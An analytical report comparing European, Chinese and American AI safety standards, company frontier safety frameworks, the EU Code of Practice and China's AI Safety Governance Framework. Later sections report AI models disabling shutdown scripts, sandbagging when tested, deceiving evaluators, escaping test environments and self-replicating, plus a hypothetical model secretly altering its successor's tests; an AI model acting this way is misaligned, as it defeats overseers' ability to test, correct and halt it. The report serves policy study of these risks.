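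The first-mover advantage is more about influence than safety, but moving first can serve both. If Chinese companies test a useful control before the ISO/IEC text is final, China's experts can bring the results to SC 42. But if China leads work on an international standard it doesn't intend to follow, it has less reason to make that standard demanding.

| Subject | International text | Europe | China |
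|---|---|---|---|
| Management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Put to members for adoption; EN 18286 for the Act | Adopted |
| Risk management | ISO/IEC 23894 | Available as guidance; prEN 18228 for the Act | GB/T 46347, which borrows the process |
| Risks of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 25568, in development | Not in the Commission's request | Separate national standard planned |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970, in development | Joint project; prEN 18229-1 for the Act | Log retention in WG9's draft for agents |

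Europe and China want very different things from AI, but they treat international standards similarly. Both accept common texts on how to organise the work, but write their own standards for determining which risks matter.

### Does divergence cost safety or protect it?

NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, warned in a report on 2024 that a more national or regional outlook could multiply standards and significantly burden manufacturers. Some of that burden falls on safety work, because testers who have to run three versions of a robustness test for three markets have less time to look for dangers that none of the tests cover. Writing three documents on one subject also takes up more of the time of scarce experts.

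Different tests also make it harder for countries to learn from each other. Yang Lei of CESI told SAC/SC42's December meeting that China was moving from an "open-loop" to a "closed-loop" AI ecosystem, in which chips, models and even evaluation methods would be domestic. This would protect Chinese companies if foreign suppliers cut them off. But if a Chinese laboratory found that a model could help someone make a weapon, a European authority might not know how that finding compared with its own test results, and would have to repeat the work.

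One argument for separate standards is that a common standard can only be as strict as enough countries will accept. If Europe had adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as its legal standard on risk, companies could have shown compliance while treating harm to other people as one business concern among many. Europe's separate text prevents that. Separate standards also limit the damage from a mistake. If every country relied on the same test and it missed a dangerous capability, there would be no other test to catch it.

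Europe's separate definition of risk is worth the incompatibility it creates, because it affects who is protected. It is harder to say the same of China's planned standard on generative AI until it is clear from the text whether the changes make it stricter or mainly suit local companies and political requirements. But separate log formats or incident categories protect almost nobody. Countries could agree on how to record that an agent ignored a shutdown command and still disagree about how many such incidents should lead to its removal from the market.

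## What current safety standards require of a developer

A developer that sells the same chatbot in Europe and China has to prepare for two different inspections. Under the European drafts, it decides how much risk is acceptable and keeps a file explaining the decision. Under China's main standard for generative AI, at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be free of all 31 listed kinds of problem.

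The table sets out what the main texts require and who decides how much risk is too much.

| Document | What the developer does | What an assessor sees | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Runs a management system for AI | Policies, assessments, audit records | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Follows guidance on risk, if it wishes | Nothing it has to show | The organisation |
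| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Builds a system that people can observe and take over | Designs and test results | The developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Reads a survey of functional safety methods | Nothing it has to show | Nobody |
| EN 18286 | Runs a quality system for complying with the AI Act | Procedures, records, a compliance strategy | The law in broad terms, the provider in detail |
| prEN 18228 | Finds, reduces and accepts risks to people | A risk management file with test reports | The provider |
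| GB/T 45654 | Filters data, tests answers and runs safeguards | Records and test results | The standard for content, mostly the provider for the rest |
| GB/T 45288 | Evaluates a large model on common measures | Evaluation results and a maturity level | Mostly the buyer |

### Managing an organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations, not to their products. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and its possible effects on people, and choose measures to deal with them. It must also audit itself, have its management review the results and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company compares its measures with this list and explains why it includes or leaves out each control.

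If the maker of the agent that pays with a company card decides that 100 unauthorised payments a day are acceptable, an outside auditor can't require a lower number, because no clause of ISO/IEC 42001 sets one. The auditor can refuse the certificate if the maker never assessed the agent's effects on people, or if it promised a monthly review and didn't hold one. A maker that loses its certificate may lose customers, but the agent's behaviour hardly affects whether the maker is certified.

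According to Smith, a European harmonised standard may not leave a provider this free to select from a list of controls.

ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so an engineer can use it as a checklist but an assessor can't use it to reject anything. It takes the steps of ISO's general standard on risk management and adds sources of risk typical of AI, including opaque models, a high level of automation and poor training data.

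### Control and functional safety

ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with the AI system itself. It covers whether people can observe what a system is doing, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources the handover takes and how to test all this. The spending agent's operator, for example, should be able to see which payments are under way, stop the agent after it has booked the flight but before it books the hotel, and deal with the half-finished trip. SESEC reports that Chinese experts led the work on the standard.

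A laboratory could test each of these abilities, so TS 8200 can support requirements that a developer could fail. But it is a framework for all kinds of automated systems, and the developer sets figures such as the longest acceptable handover time. A developer can ignore it without consequences unless a customer or a law refers to it.

The functional safety project has so far produced only TR 5469, which sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

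- Engineers can develop it under existing functional safety standards.
- Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can fill the gaps with additional methods.
- No known set of methods is enough.

Existing standards contain numerical limits. IEC 61508 sets a maximum failure rate for each of its four safety integrity levels. A protective function that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours at level 2, and less than one per ten million hours at level 3. The developer's risk analysis determines which level the function needs.

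International committees can agree on thresholds when they have something to measure. Engineers have decades of failure data on valves and relays but nothing comparable for a large neural network, which makes the specification that will follow TR 5469 hard to write.

### EN 18286: a quality system with a legal purpose

EN 18286 looks much like ISO/IEC 42001 at first glance. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft required the provider to keep an up-to-date list of the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and write a strategy for meeting them. The strategy had to cover the essential requirements for high-risk systems, data management, serious incidents and monitoring after release. Later clauses dealt with design, testing, suppliers, changes to the system and environmental sustainability.

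For each essential requirement, the provider could rely on a harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. In one of the draft's examples, a company that makes AI fall detectors uses a solution it developed itself after an in-depth risk assessment. The provider can't leave out a legal requirement just because it considers the requirement unimportant.

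EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in that it defines quality as compliance with the law, and its draft required procedures to be effective in achieving that compliance. A company with tidy records that keeps releasing inaccurate recruitment tools would have trouble showing that its procedures are effective. But the provider sets its own measurable "quality objectives", and EN 18286 leaves the detail on accuracy to other standards.

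A provider could fail EN 18286 by having no procedure for reporting serious incidents, for example, and an assessor would quickly notice the gap. The draft defined serious incidents to include a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

Smith explains that most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own quality systems. When a notified body does the assessment, as it may for biometric identification, it examines the documents, reviews how the provider keeps the quality system effective, assesses proposed changes to it and continues to monitor it after approval.

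### prEN 18228: from hazard to accepted risk

The European draft on risk management goes further into the product. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, the 71-page draft of May 2026, adapts the methods of product safety to AI. Its clauses lead the provider through these steps:

1. Adopt a policy on how to decide which risks are acceptable, and use it to set criteria.
2. Describe the system's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could create risk.
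3. Identify hazards and the situations in which they could harm someone.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. Compare each risk with the criteria.
6. Plan and carry out tests, including tests in real-world conditions where needed.
7. Reduce the risks and verify that the measures work.
8. Decide whether each remaining risk is acceptable, and then whether all of them together are.
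9. Review the process, collect information before and after release, and act on it.

The provider keeps the results in a risk management file, which is the assessor's main evidence. Under Article 9 of the AI Act, tests must use measures and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, so European law requires numbers but lets the provider choose them. The Act also requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before relying on safeguards, instructions and training.

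CEN-CENELEC defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The company that wants to sell the product therefore has to work out what society would accept. The draft calls consultation useful for this. Its annexes on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria are informative, which means they add no requirements.

The draft defines harm widely enough to include interference with a fundamental right, even if nobody suffers a loss, and this slightly limits the provider's freedom. If a chatbot shows one customer's account to another, it has harmed the account holder, whether or not the other customer misuses the information. The provider can still decide how many such incidents are acceptable.

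A provider would fail prEN 18228 if it ignored an obvious misuse, had no objective criteria, or released a system whose remaining risk exceeded the limit the provider had set. This makes the draft more demanding than a general promise to manage risk, but a careless company can still set a generous limit and stay within it.

The text could still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry ended only on 11 November 2026, and publication is planned for the end of March 2027.

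### GB/T 45654: pass marks for content

China's GB/T 45654 sets the clearest numbers of any text in the table. The standard, published as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to pornography and harmful false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, region, gender or health.
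- Five concern commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

An answer passes if it contains none of the 31. For training data, the standard uses the term "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first four groups.

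| Subject of the test | Sample | Pass mark | Status of the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Requirement |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | For reference |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable | For reference |
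| Answers | At least 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable | Requirement |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused | For reference |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused | For reference |

The last row prevents a model from passing simply by refusing every question. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a model can't just refuse to discuss these subjects, but its answers still can't contain forbidden content.

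The status column reflects a change from the standard's predecessor, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in which all six pass marks were requirements. The national standard kept two in its main text and moved the other four to an appendix labelled "for reference". A company whose model refuses only 93% of the forbidden questions has therefore not broken a numerical requirement, but it would be unwise to rely on that, because the regulator uses the standard when deciding whether a service can launch.

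Other changes loosened some requirements and tightened others. The 2024 document required companies to act when a user entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the standard specifies only "a certain number of times" a day. But the standard now requires a separate sample of 4,000 training items for each of text, images, audio and video, and the test questions must cover every language the service supports.

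The national standard also dropped a passage on long-term risks. In that passage, published in 2024, SAC/TC260 told providers to pay close attention to these risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy and modify itself, and focus on AI's possible use for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. The passage included no test, so almost any provider could comply. Removing it changed little about what companies had to prove, but the standard that developers have to work with no longer covers these risks.

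### How much the pass marks prove

The provider writes its own test questions. Its question bank should contain at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others, and the provider should update it every month. The appendix doesn't specify how difficult the questions have to be, so a company could reach 99% with questions that any competent model would answer correctly. The regulator's own tests are a useful check against this.

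The results are also pooled across risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 20 about privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that gave away personal information every time could still score about 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this, though the smaller categories would need larger samples.

A pass rate also does not measure how severe the failures are. An answer that defames an actor and one that persuades a patient to stop taking insulin each count as one failure in 1,000. prEN 18228 requires the provider to consider the severity of each harm, so the insulin answer could be unacceptable even if it were very rare.

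For the Chinese assessment, the State Administration for Market Regulation describes 22 items for an assessor to check, only three of which use a percentage as a pass mark. For the rest, the assessor mainly reads records, interviews staff or tries out the service. One item is whether the people who review the training data labels are different from those who wrote them. Another is whether users can easily stop the company from training on their messages, for instance within four clicks.

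Some of these items are as vague as anything in the European drafts. The provider must combine foreign and domestic training data "reasonably", and the number of people who monitor the service must suit its size. A service for medical or financial information needs protective measures that match the risk, but the provider has to work out what they are.

The numerical tests also measure only what a service writes. If the spending agent makes 50 unauthorised payments and confirms each one politely, its messages could all pass. Chinese committees are addressing agents' actions separately, in the planned mandatory standard for agents.

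The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft companion standard on training data, says in its introduction that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. GB/T 45654 has the same mixture of aims, so a model that passes has met content rules as well as requirements meant to protect users.

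### GB/T 45288: comparing large models

GB/T 45288, by contrast, is meant to address users' difficulty in telling how good large models are. According to the introduction to its first part, issued in February 2025, Chinese institutions had produced more than 100 large models and rankings. The first part sets general requirements for computing resources, tools, data, models, applications and service platforms, and the other two cover evaluation and service maturity.

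An evaluation under GB/T 45288 can help a hospital or a railway company choose between two models by giving it comparable results. The buyer decides what is good enough. The standard is voluntary, but a developer with a poor result may lose the contract.

The series is a weak basis for a safety limit, however. It defines a large model as one with at least roughly 100 million parameters, a threshold too low today to single out the most capable models. Its maturity levels also reflect how well a company provides its service, so a company could reach a high level while selling a dangerous model.

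### One chatbot, two assessments

Suppose a bank offers the same customer-service chatbot in Germany and China. It answers questions about accounts and decides whether customers qualify for a small overdraft. The overdraft decisions matter for the European assessment because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service agents as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions. For other customer-service agents, the AI Act mainly requires transparency, such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

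In Germany, the bank works through prEN 18228. Its team describes the chatbot's purpose and considers how customers might misuse it, for example by entering somebody else's details. According to Nannini and colleagues, the team must also consider how autonomous the chatbot is and how much its behaviour adapts during use. A chatbot that grants overdrafts itself therefore needs closer examination than one that only advises an employee on whether to grant them.

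One hazard on the team's list is that the chatbot may misunderstand people who write German as a second language. The hazardous situation arises when such a person applies for an overdraft, and the harm is an unfair refusal. In tests, the chatbot wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants who write fluent German and 9% of the others. The bank's criteria allow a gap of one percentage point, so the bank has to act. It changes the design so that the chatbot can approve overdrafts itself but has to pass every possible refusal to an employee. The team repeats the test, checks that the employees do not reproduce the gap and records the remaining risk.

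To prepare for GB/T 45654 in China, the bank checks its sources of training data, samples the data and writes 2,000 test questions on the 31 risks. It also writes questions the chatbot should refuse and questions it should answer. Because this is a specialised service, the bank may leave Chinese history out of the questions to answer, but history questions then belong among those to refuse. A chatbot that gives a correct and harmless answer about the Tang dynasty can therefore lose points. The bank also has to set up a complaints channel and keep enough staff to monitor the service.

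The Chinese assessment would probably miss the unfair refusals. Suppose the chatbot wrongly rejects twice as many qualified applicants from one region because they phrase their requests differently. Every rejected customer receives the same polite message, which contains nothing discriminatory. The standard lists regional discrimination as a risk, but its test checks single answers for discriminatory content and does not compare groups of customers. An assessor might ask about bias when checking the protective measures for financial services, but the scores would not reveal the disparity.

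The European assessment could miss a different failure. Suppose the chatbot insults ethnic groups in its answers to 120 of 1,000 provocative questions. The German team might set the acceptable rate at 15%, arguing that few customers provoke a bank's chatbot and that an insult on a screen does little damage. The 12% rate would then be within the limit, and the file would be complete. If an assessor found the same 120 failures in a Chinese sample, the chatbot would score 88% and fail.

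A good European assessor would object that 15% doesn't reflect the values of society, but prEN 18228 contains no figure to support the objection. Providers of credit systems normally assess themselves, so there may be no outside assessor. An authority would probably look at the file only after complaints.

### Do process standards certify paperwork?

Critics would see the 15% limit as typical of process standards. Two banks could both claim to follow the same standard, with equally complete files, even if one accepted five times as many unfair refusals as the other. A customer could not tell from the claim which chatbot was safer. The problem is worst for ISO/IEC 42001, because companies can show its certificate to people who mistake it for a safety test of the product.

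CEN-CENELEC defends EN 18286 as a concrete framework that makes the development and maintenance of AI systems more consistent and helps engineers put regulation into practice. This is a fair point about companies that had no procedures before. If nobody at a bank is responsible for complaints, for example, the bank may not notice unfair refusals for years.

A stronger defence is that a provider following a process can find dangers that the standard's drafters didn't think of. The Chinese list of 31 risks barely changed between February 2024 and April 2025, although companies began to release agents during that time. A provider that follows prEN 18228 has to look for the hazards of its own system, including any that come from a new ability to spend money. This only works if the provider looks properly, but a fixed list wouldn't help even a careful provider find hazards that aren't on it.

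Fixed tests also encourage companies to train models to pass them. GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible during development, but no clause requires developers to keep those questions separate from the final assessment questions. A model could learn to handle 2,000 known questions and fail on 2,000 new ones. Developers are more likely to notice such failures if their process includes monitoring after release.

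Records are also useful after an accident. If the German bank wrote down in March that it would accept insults in 15% of provoked conversations, it can't claim in October that nobody foresaw the problem. An authority or a court can ask who approved the limit and on what evidence. This should make managers more careful when they sign, especially if they expect someone to read the file.

On balance, the criticism is convincing for ISO/IEC 42001 but only partly convincing for prEN 18228, which requires the provider to run tests and stay within its own limits. It also applies to much of GB/T 45654, because 19 of the 22 items in the Chinese assessment have no numerical pass mark.

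Europe could answer part of the criticism without agreeing on common thresholds. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to state their products' accuracy in the instructions for use. If they also had to publish their criteria for acceptable risk, a bank choosing between two chatbots could see that one supplier tolerates a 15% rate of insults and the other 1%.

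## Where rules for the most capable models are written

Several AI developers write and publish documents that set criteria for unacceptable risk, but only for their most capable models. European officials and American lawmakers have based rules on these documents, and China's cybersecurity committee, TC260, describes many of the same dangers in a policy framework. None of these texts is a technical standard, but they address loss of control and dangerous capabilities more directly than the standards committees do.

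### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of that company's framework. That month, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable.

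A developer's safety framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. The developer names an ability that could lead to catastrophe, decides how to test for it, and promises certain safeguards if a model comes close to having it. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds for such abilities Critical Capability Levels. In the first version of its framework, one level described a model that could rent hardware and run copies of itself.

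The company published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in two years. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third, which covered more kinds of risk, including models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down. The April 2026 version combines misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, with the risks of AI that does machine learning research. Combining them makes sense because a model with the wrong aims could do more damage if it also helped build its successors.

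The main weakness is that the same company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. The April version raised a security standard, but the review found that it still relied on internal judgment, with little outside accountability. A company can also loosen its own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

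China also has such a text, a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory's director now chairs WG9, TC260's AI safety group, so the group could use the framework as a first draft of a standard.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, but most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice rather than the Act.

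The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, which began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but little more than nine months after drafting began. By comparison, EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 29 months just to get from the Commission's first request to the enquiry.

The Code was faster partly because the experts wrote it and no national body had a vote. This arrangement also gave safety researchers a larger role than they usually have on standards committees. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, led the group on technical safeguards. Companies still had influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory objected that large developers had separate workshops with the experts.

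The Code's transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models broadly, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. The table draws mainly on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Step | What a signatory commits to |
|---|---|
| Framework | Write a safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk, and give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it |
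| Identification | List possible risks and write scenarios; always examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Analysis | Test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release |
| Acceptance | Compare each risk, and all of them together, with the criteria, allowing a safety margin |
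| Decision | Continue development or release only if the risks are acceptable; otherwise add safeguards, restrict use or withdraw the model |
| Reporting | Send the AI Office a report on the model before release, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines |

The margin matters most when a result is close to the limit. For example, a developer's highest acceptable tier for loss of control might end where a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to rent computing power and run a copy of itself. A new model succeeds in 22%, but the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, and someone may later find a way around the safeguards. If the developer allows a margin of ten percentage points for these possibilities, the effective limit is 20%. The model has crossed that limit, so the developer has to reduce the risk before going on.

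The developer, not the Code, sets the 30% and the ten points, just as a provider chooses its own limits under prEN 18228, the European draft on risk management. But the Code restricts that choice in ways the draft does not. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe a level of risk that none of the developer's models has reached. The developer therefore has to decide what would be too dangerous before it has a finished product that it wants to sell.

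Signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including variants with few safeguards, unless an equally safe model is already available. They promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Signatories have two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. They keep their records for at least ten years but need to publish only summaries, so customers see much less than the AI Office.

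Developers and officials could still disagree about what counts as loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises two existing regulations for not defining the term precisely enough for consistent oversight. For AI that a developer uses internally, the paper proposes defining it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to code, infrastructure or testing in time to prevent serious harm. This definition would cover a model that secretly altered the tests for its successor, even if it never left the developer's systems.

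### The Code's legal status

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer was on the original list. Whether or not they signed, all developers that offer such models in the EU have the legal duties behind the Code. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

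The Commission has judged the Code adequate, so a signatory can use it to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own method of complying is adequate. Neither route gives the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. In practice, the main benefit of signing is that the AI Office checks the developer against a text they both already know.

Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". The Act gives little guidance on a standard that covers only some of the duties, such as one on reporting test results. The sensible reading is that developers could still rely on the Code for the rest. The Commission has not requested any standard on these models, so nothing is yet set to replace the Code.

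If a standard does come, the European committee, JTC 21, would probably start from the Code. Decisions about what the standard requires would then pass from independent experts to national standards bodies, which might add clearer tests or drop the commitments their members found hardest to meet.

### Three versions of China's framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In it, the committee lists risks, matches them with technical countermeasures and recommends what governments, companies and users should do. The framework has no legal force. The table shows how its treatment of three subjects changed.

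| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future possibility, listed under ethical risks | A future possibility after a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing it becomes a principle | Early signs in existing models, listed as a model safety risk; also a long-term danger |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model spread to products built on it | The same, and criminals can train malicious models more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and fixes do not reach every copy |
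| Grading of risks | A general call to classify systems, and to register those above a computing threshold | By level of intelligence, type of use and scale | The same three factors |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. But its technical countermeasures for ethical risks mostly concerned discrimination, and only one, emergency controls for AI in key sectors, was relevant to loss of control. The framework was more concrete about weapons. Developers were to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training and improve their ability to trace how people used their systems.

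Version 2.0 went further on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about weapons, and to its proposals for "circuit breakers" and one-click controls in extreme situations. They found its remedy for open models unsatisfying because it amounted to assessing more carefully how flaws spread.

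In the third version, TC260 now treats part of the problem as current rather than future. It lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, bypass security, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A separate box describes reported cases in which models changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

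TC260 does not name the models, but similar incidents were in the news that summer. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that escaped OpenAI agents had intruded on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. These incidents make it harder to treat the subject as speculation or as a problem only for American developers.

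The framework nevertheless makes innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). Version 1.0 had a similar phrase, and in both versions TC260 also calls preventing risk the starting point and ultimate goal. The wording leaves officials free to favour either innovation or risk prevention. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

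A text without legal force can still affect companies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, argued in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the third version as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. This is plausible because a recommended standard already helps determine which chatbots can launch in China. However, the benchmark would be hard to apply to deception until there is an agreed test for deception.

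### Which risks reached the standards

In January 2025, four months after its first framework, TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System for comment. According to SESEC, the plan linked standards to the framework's three types of risk within AI itself and four types in its use. One of the four was ethical risk, so the plan at least had a category that could cover AI that escapes human control. The third version's additions came 20 months later, so the plan could not have been a response to them.

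AI Safety in China noted that the committee had still not updated the plan by April 2026, seven months after version 2.0 of the framework came out. WG9 was still working on the structure of the standards system in July, according to 每日新闻摘录. Individual projects are therefore the best evidence of which risks have moved from the framework into standards.

| Risk | Place in the framework | Place in standards |
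|---|---|---|
| People mistake AI content for real | From 1.0 | Labelling standards, in force since September 2025 |
| Agents misuse their permissions | A separate section in 3.0 | Planned mandatory standard for agents |
| AI helps someone make a weapon | From 1.0, in more detail in 2.0 | A passage without a test in 2024, gone from the 2025 national standard |
| AI escapes human control | From 1.0 | Emergency shutdown in the planned standard for agents |
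| A model deceives its evaluators | Described in 3.0 | Not named in TC260's priorities for 2026 |
| AI improves itself beyond human control | Described in 3.0 | Not named in TC260's priorities for 2026 |

Standards work has moved fastest on ordinary risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies risk grading as one of the main changes in the second version. Ten days after publishing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. In January 2026 it issued a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI. The guide's drafters included two state banks and government centres for health, education and transport.

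There has been less progress on the last two rows of the table. The framework has mentioned loss of control since 2024, but only the part that concerns everyday agents is covered by a standards project. A shutdown button would be weak protection against a model that disables shutdown scripts. It is too early, though, to blame TC260 for not standardising what it described in September 2026.

Government guidelines filled some of the gap in the meantime. In May 2026 China's internet regulator (the CAC) and other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave final decisions to users. They are more specific than the framework's principles, but they don't include a test either.

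Testing may be the main obstacle. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV in September that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. All three are easier to measure than deception. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led benchmark, which Chinese authorities began building in July, also addresses familiar problems such as data leaks and false answers.

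### American state laws and NIST

US states have gone further than the federal government in making companies' frameworks enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. A company that breaks its published promises can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

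SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it doesn't name any standard or require them to adopt one. A developer could explain that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its work and its own tests to decide whether to release a model. If a committee published a good test for dangerous capabilities, SB 53 would put pressure on developers to explain whether and how they used it, but they could probably still choose a different test.

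New York's RAISE Act follows a model similar to California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the trade publication The Paypers, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under both laws, the developer writes the detailed rules and the state enforces them. This gives a careful company some reason to promise less, since it could pay a penalty for missing a strict target that a less ambitious rival never set.

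Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Without a common standard, auditors would probably assess a developer against its own framework. They could then tell whether the company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were good enough. Auditors' need for common criteria could therefore give standards committees a stronger reason to act than the laws' general references to standards do.

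NIST, the US standards institute, publishes guidance that companies can cite. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Both documents are voluntary and let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a developer can follow them and still release a model that poses serious risks.

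Other laws can give these documents more weight. Texas, for instance, offers a legal defence to companies that discover violations through their own internal review and substantially follow the NIST supplement or a comparable framework. NIST's centre CAISI also tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2024 and 2025, NIST circulated drafts of guidance on managing the misuse of such models.

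NIST's "zero drafts" may do more for future standards than another framework would. NIST writes an early text with help from the public and offers it to the standards bodies. The first drafts' subjects included documentation and testing. A committee that starts with such a draft depends less on whichever company has a finished manual to contribute. But the committee can still change the text, and NIST can't make it binding.

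### A stage before standards or a substitute

These texts agree on much despite their legal differences. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. The European Code contains much of the same procedure.

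Contributors to the report included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and the British standards body BSI, as well as Wei Kai, one of WG9's vice-chairs. The report does not represent their institutions' positions. But people who can propose standards have helped discuss its ideas, so the ideas are more likely to reach the committees later.

China already has a route for that transfer. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV that users and security companies could turn shared experience into association standards, and later into sector or national ones. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with NIST's. The labelling standards support that expectation. For subjects that regulators already want to control, the framework is an early stage of standardisation.

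For catastrophic risks, the texts have so far worked more as a substitute for standards. European developers can comply with the law through the Code, and the Commission can supervise them without a standard. In California, a company's framework becomes enforceable as soon as the company publishes it. Those who would have to request a standard can therefore manage without one. Companies that have built their procedures around the existing texts also have little reason to start again, and some developers have already written frameworks around the Code's four main risks.

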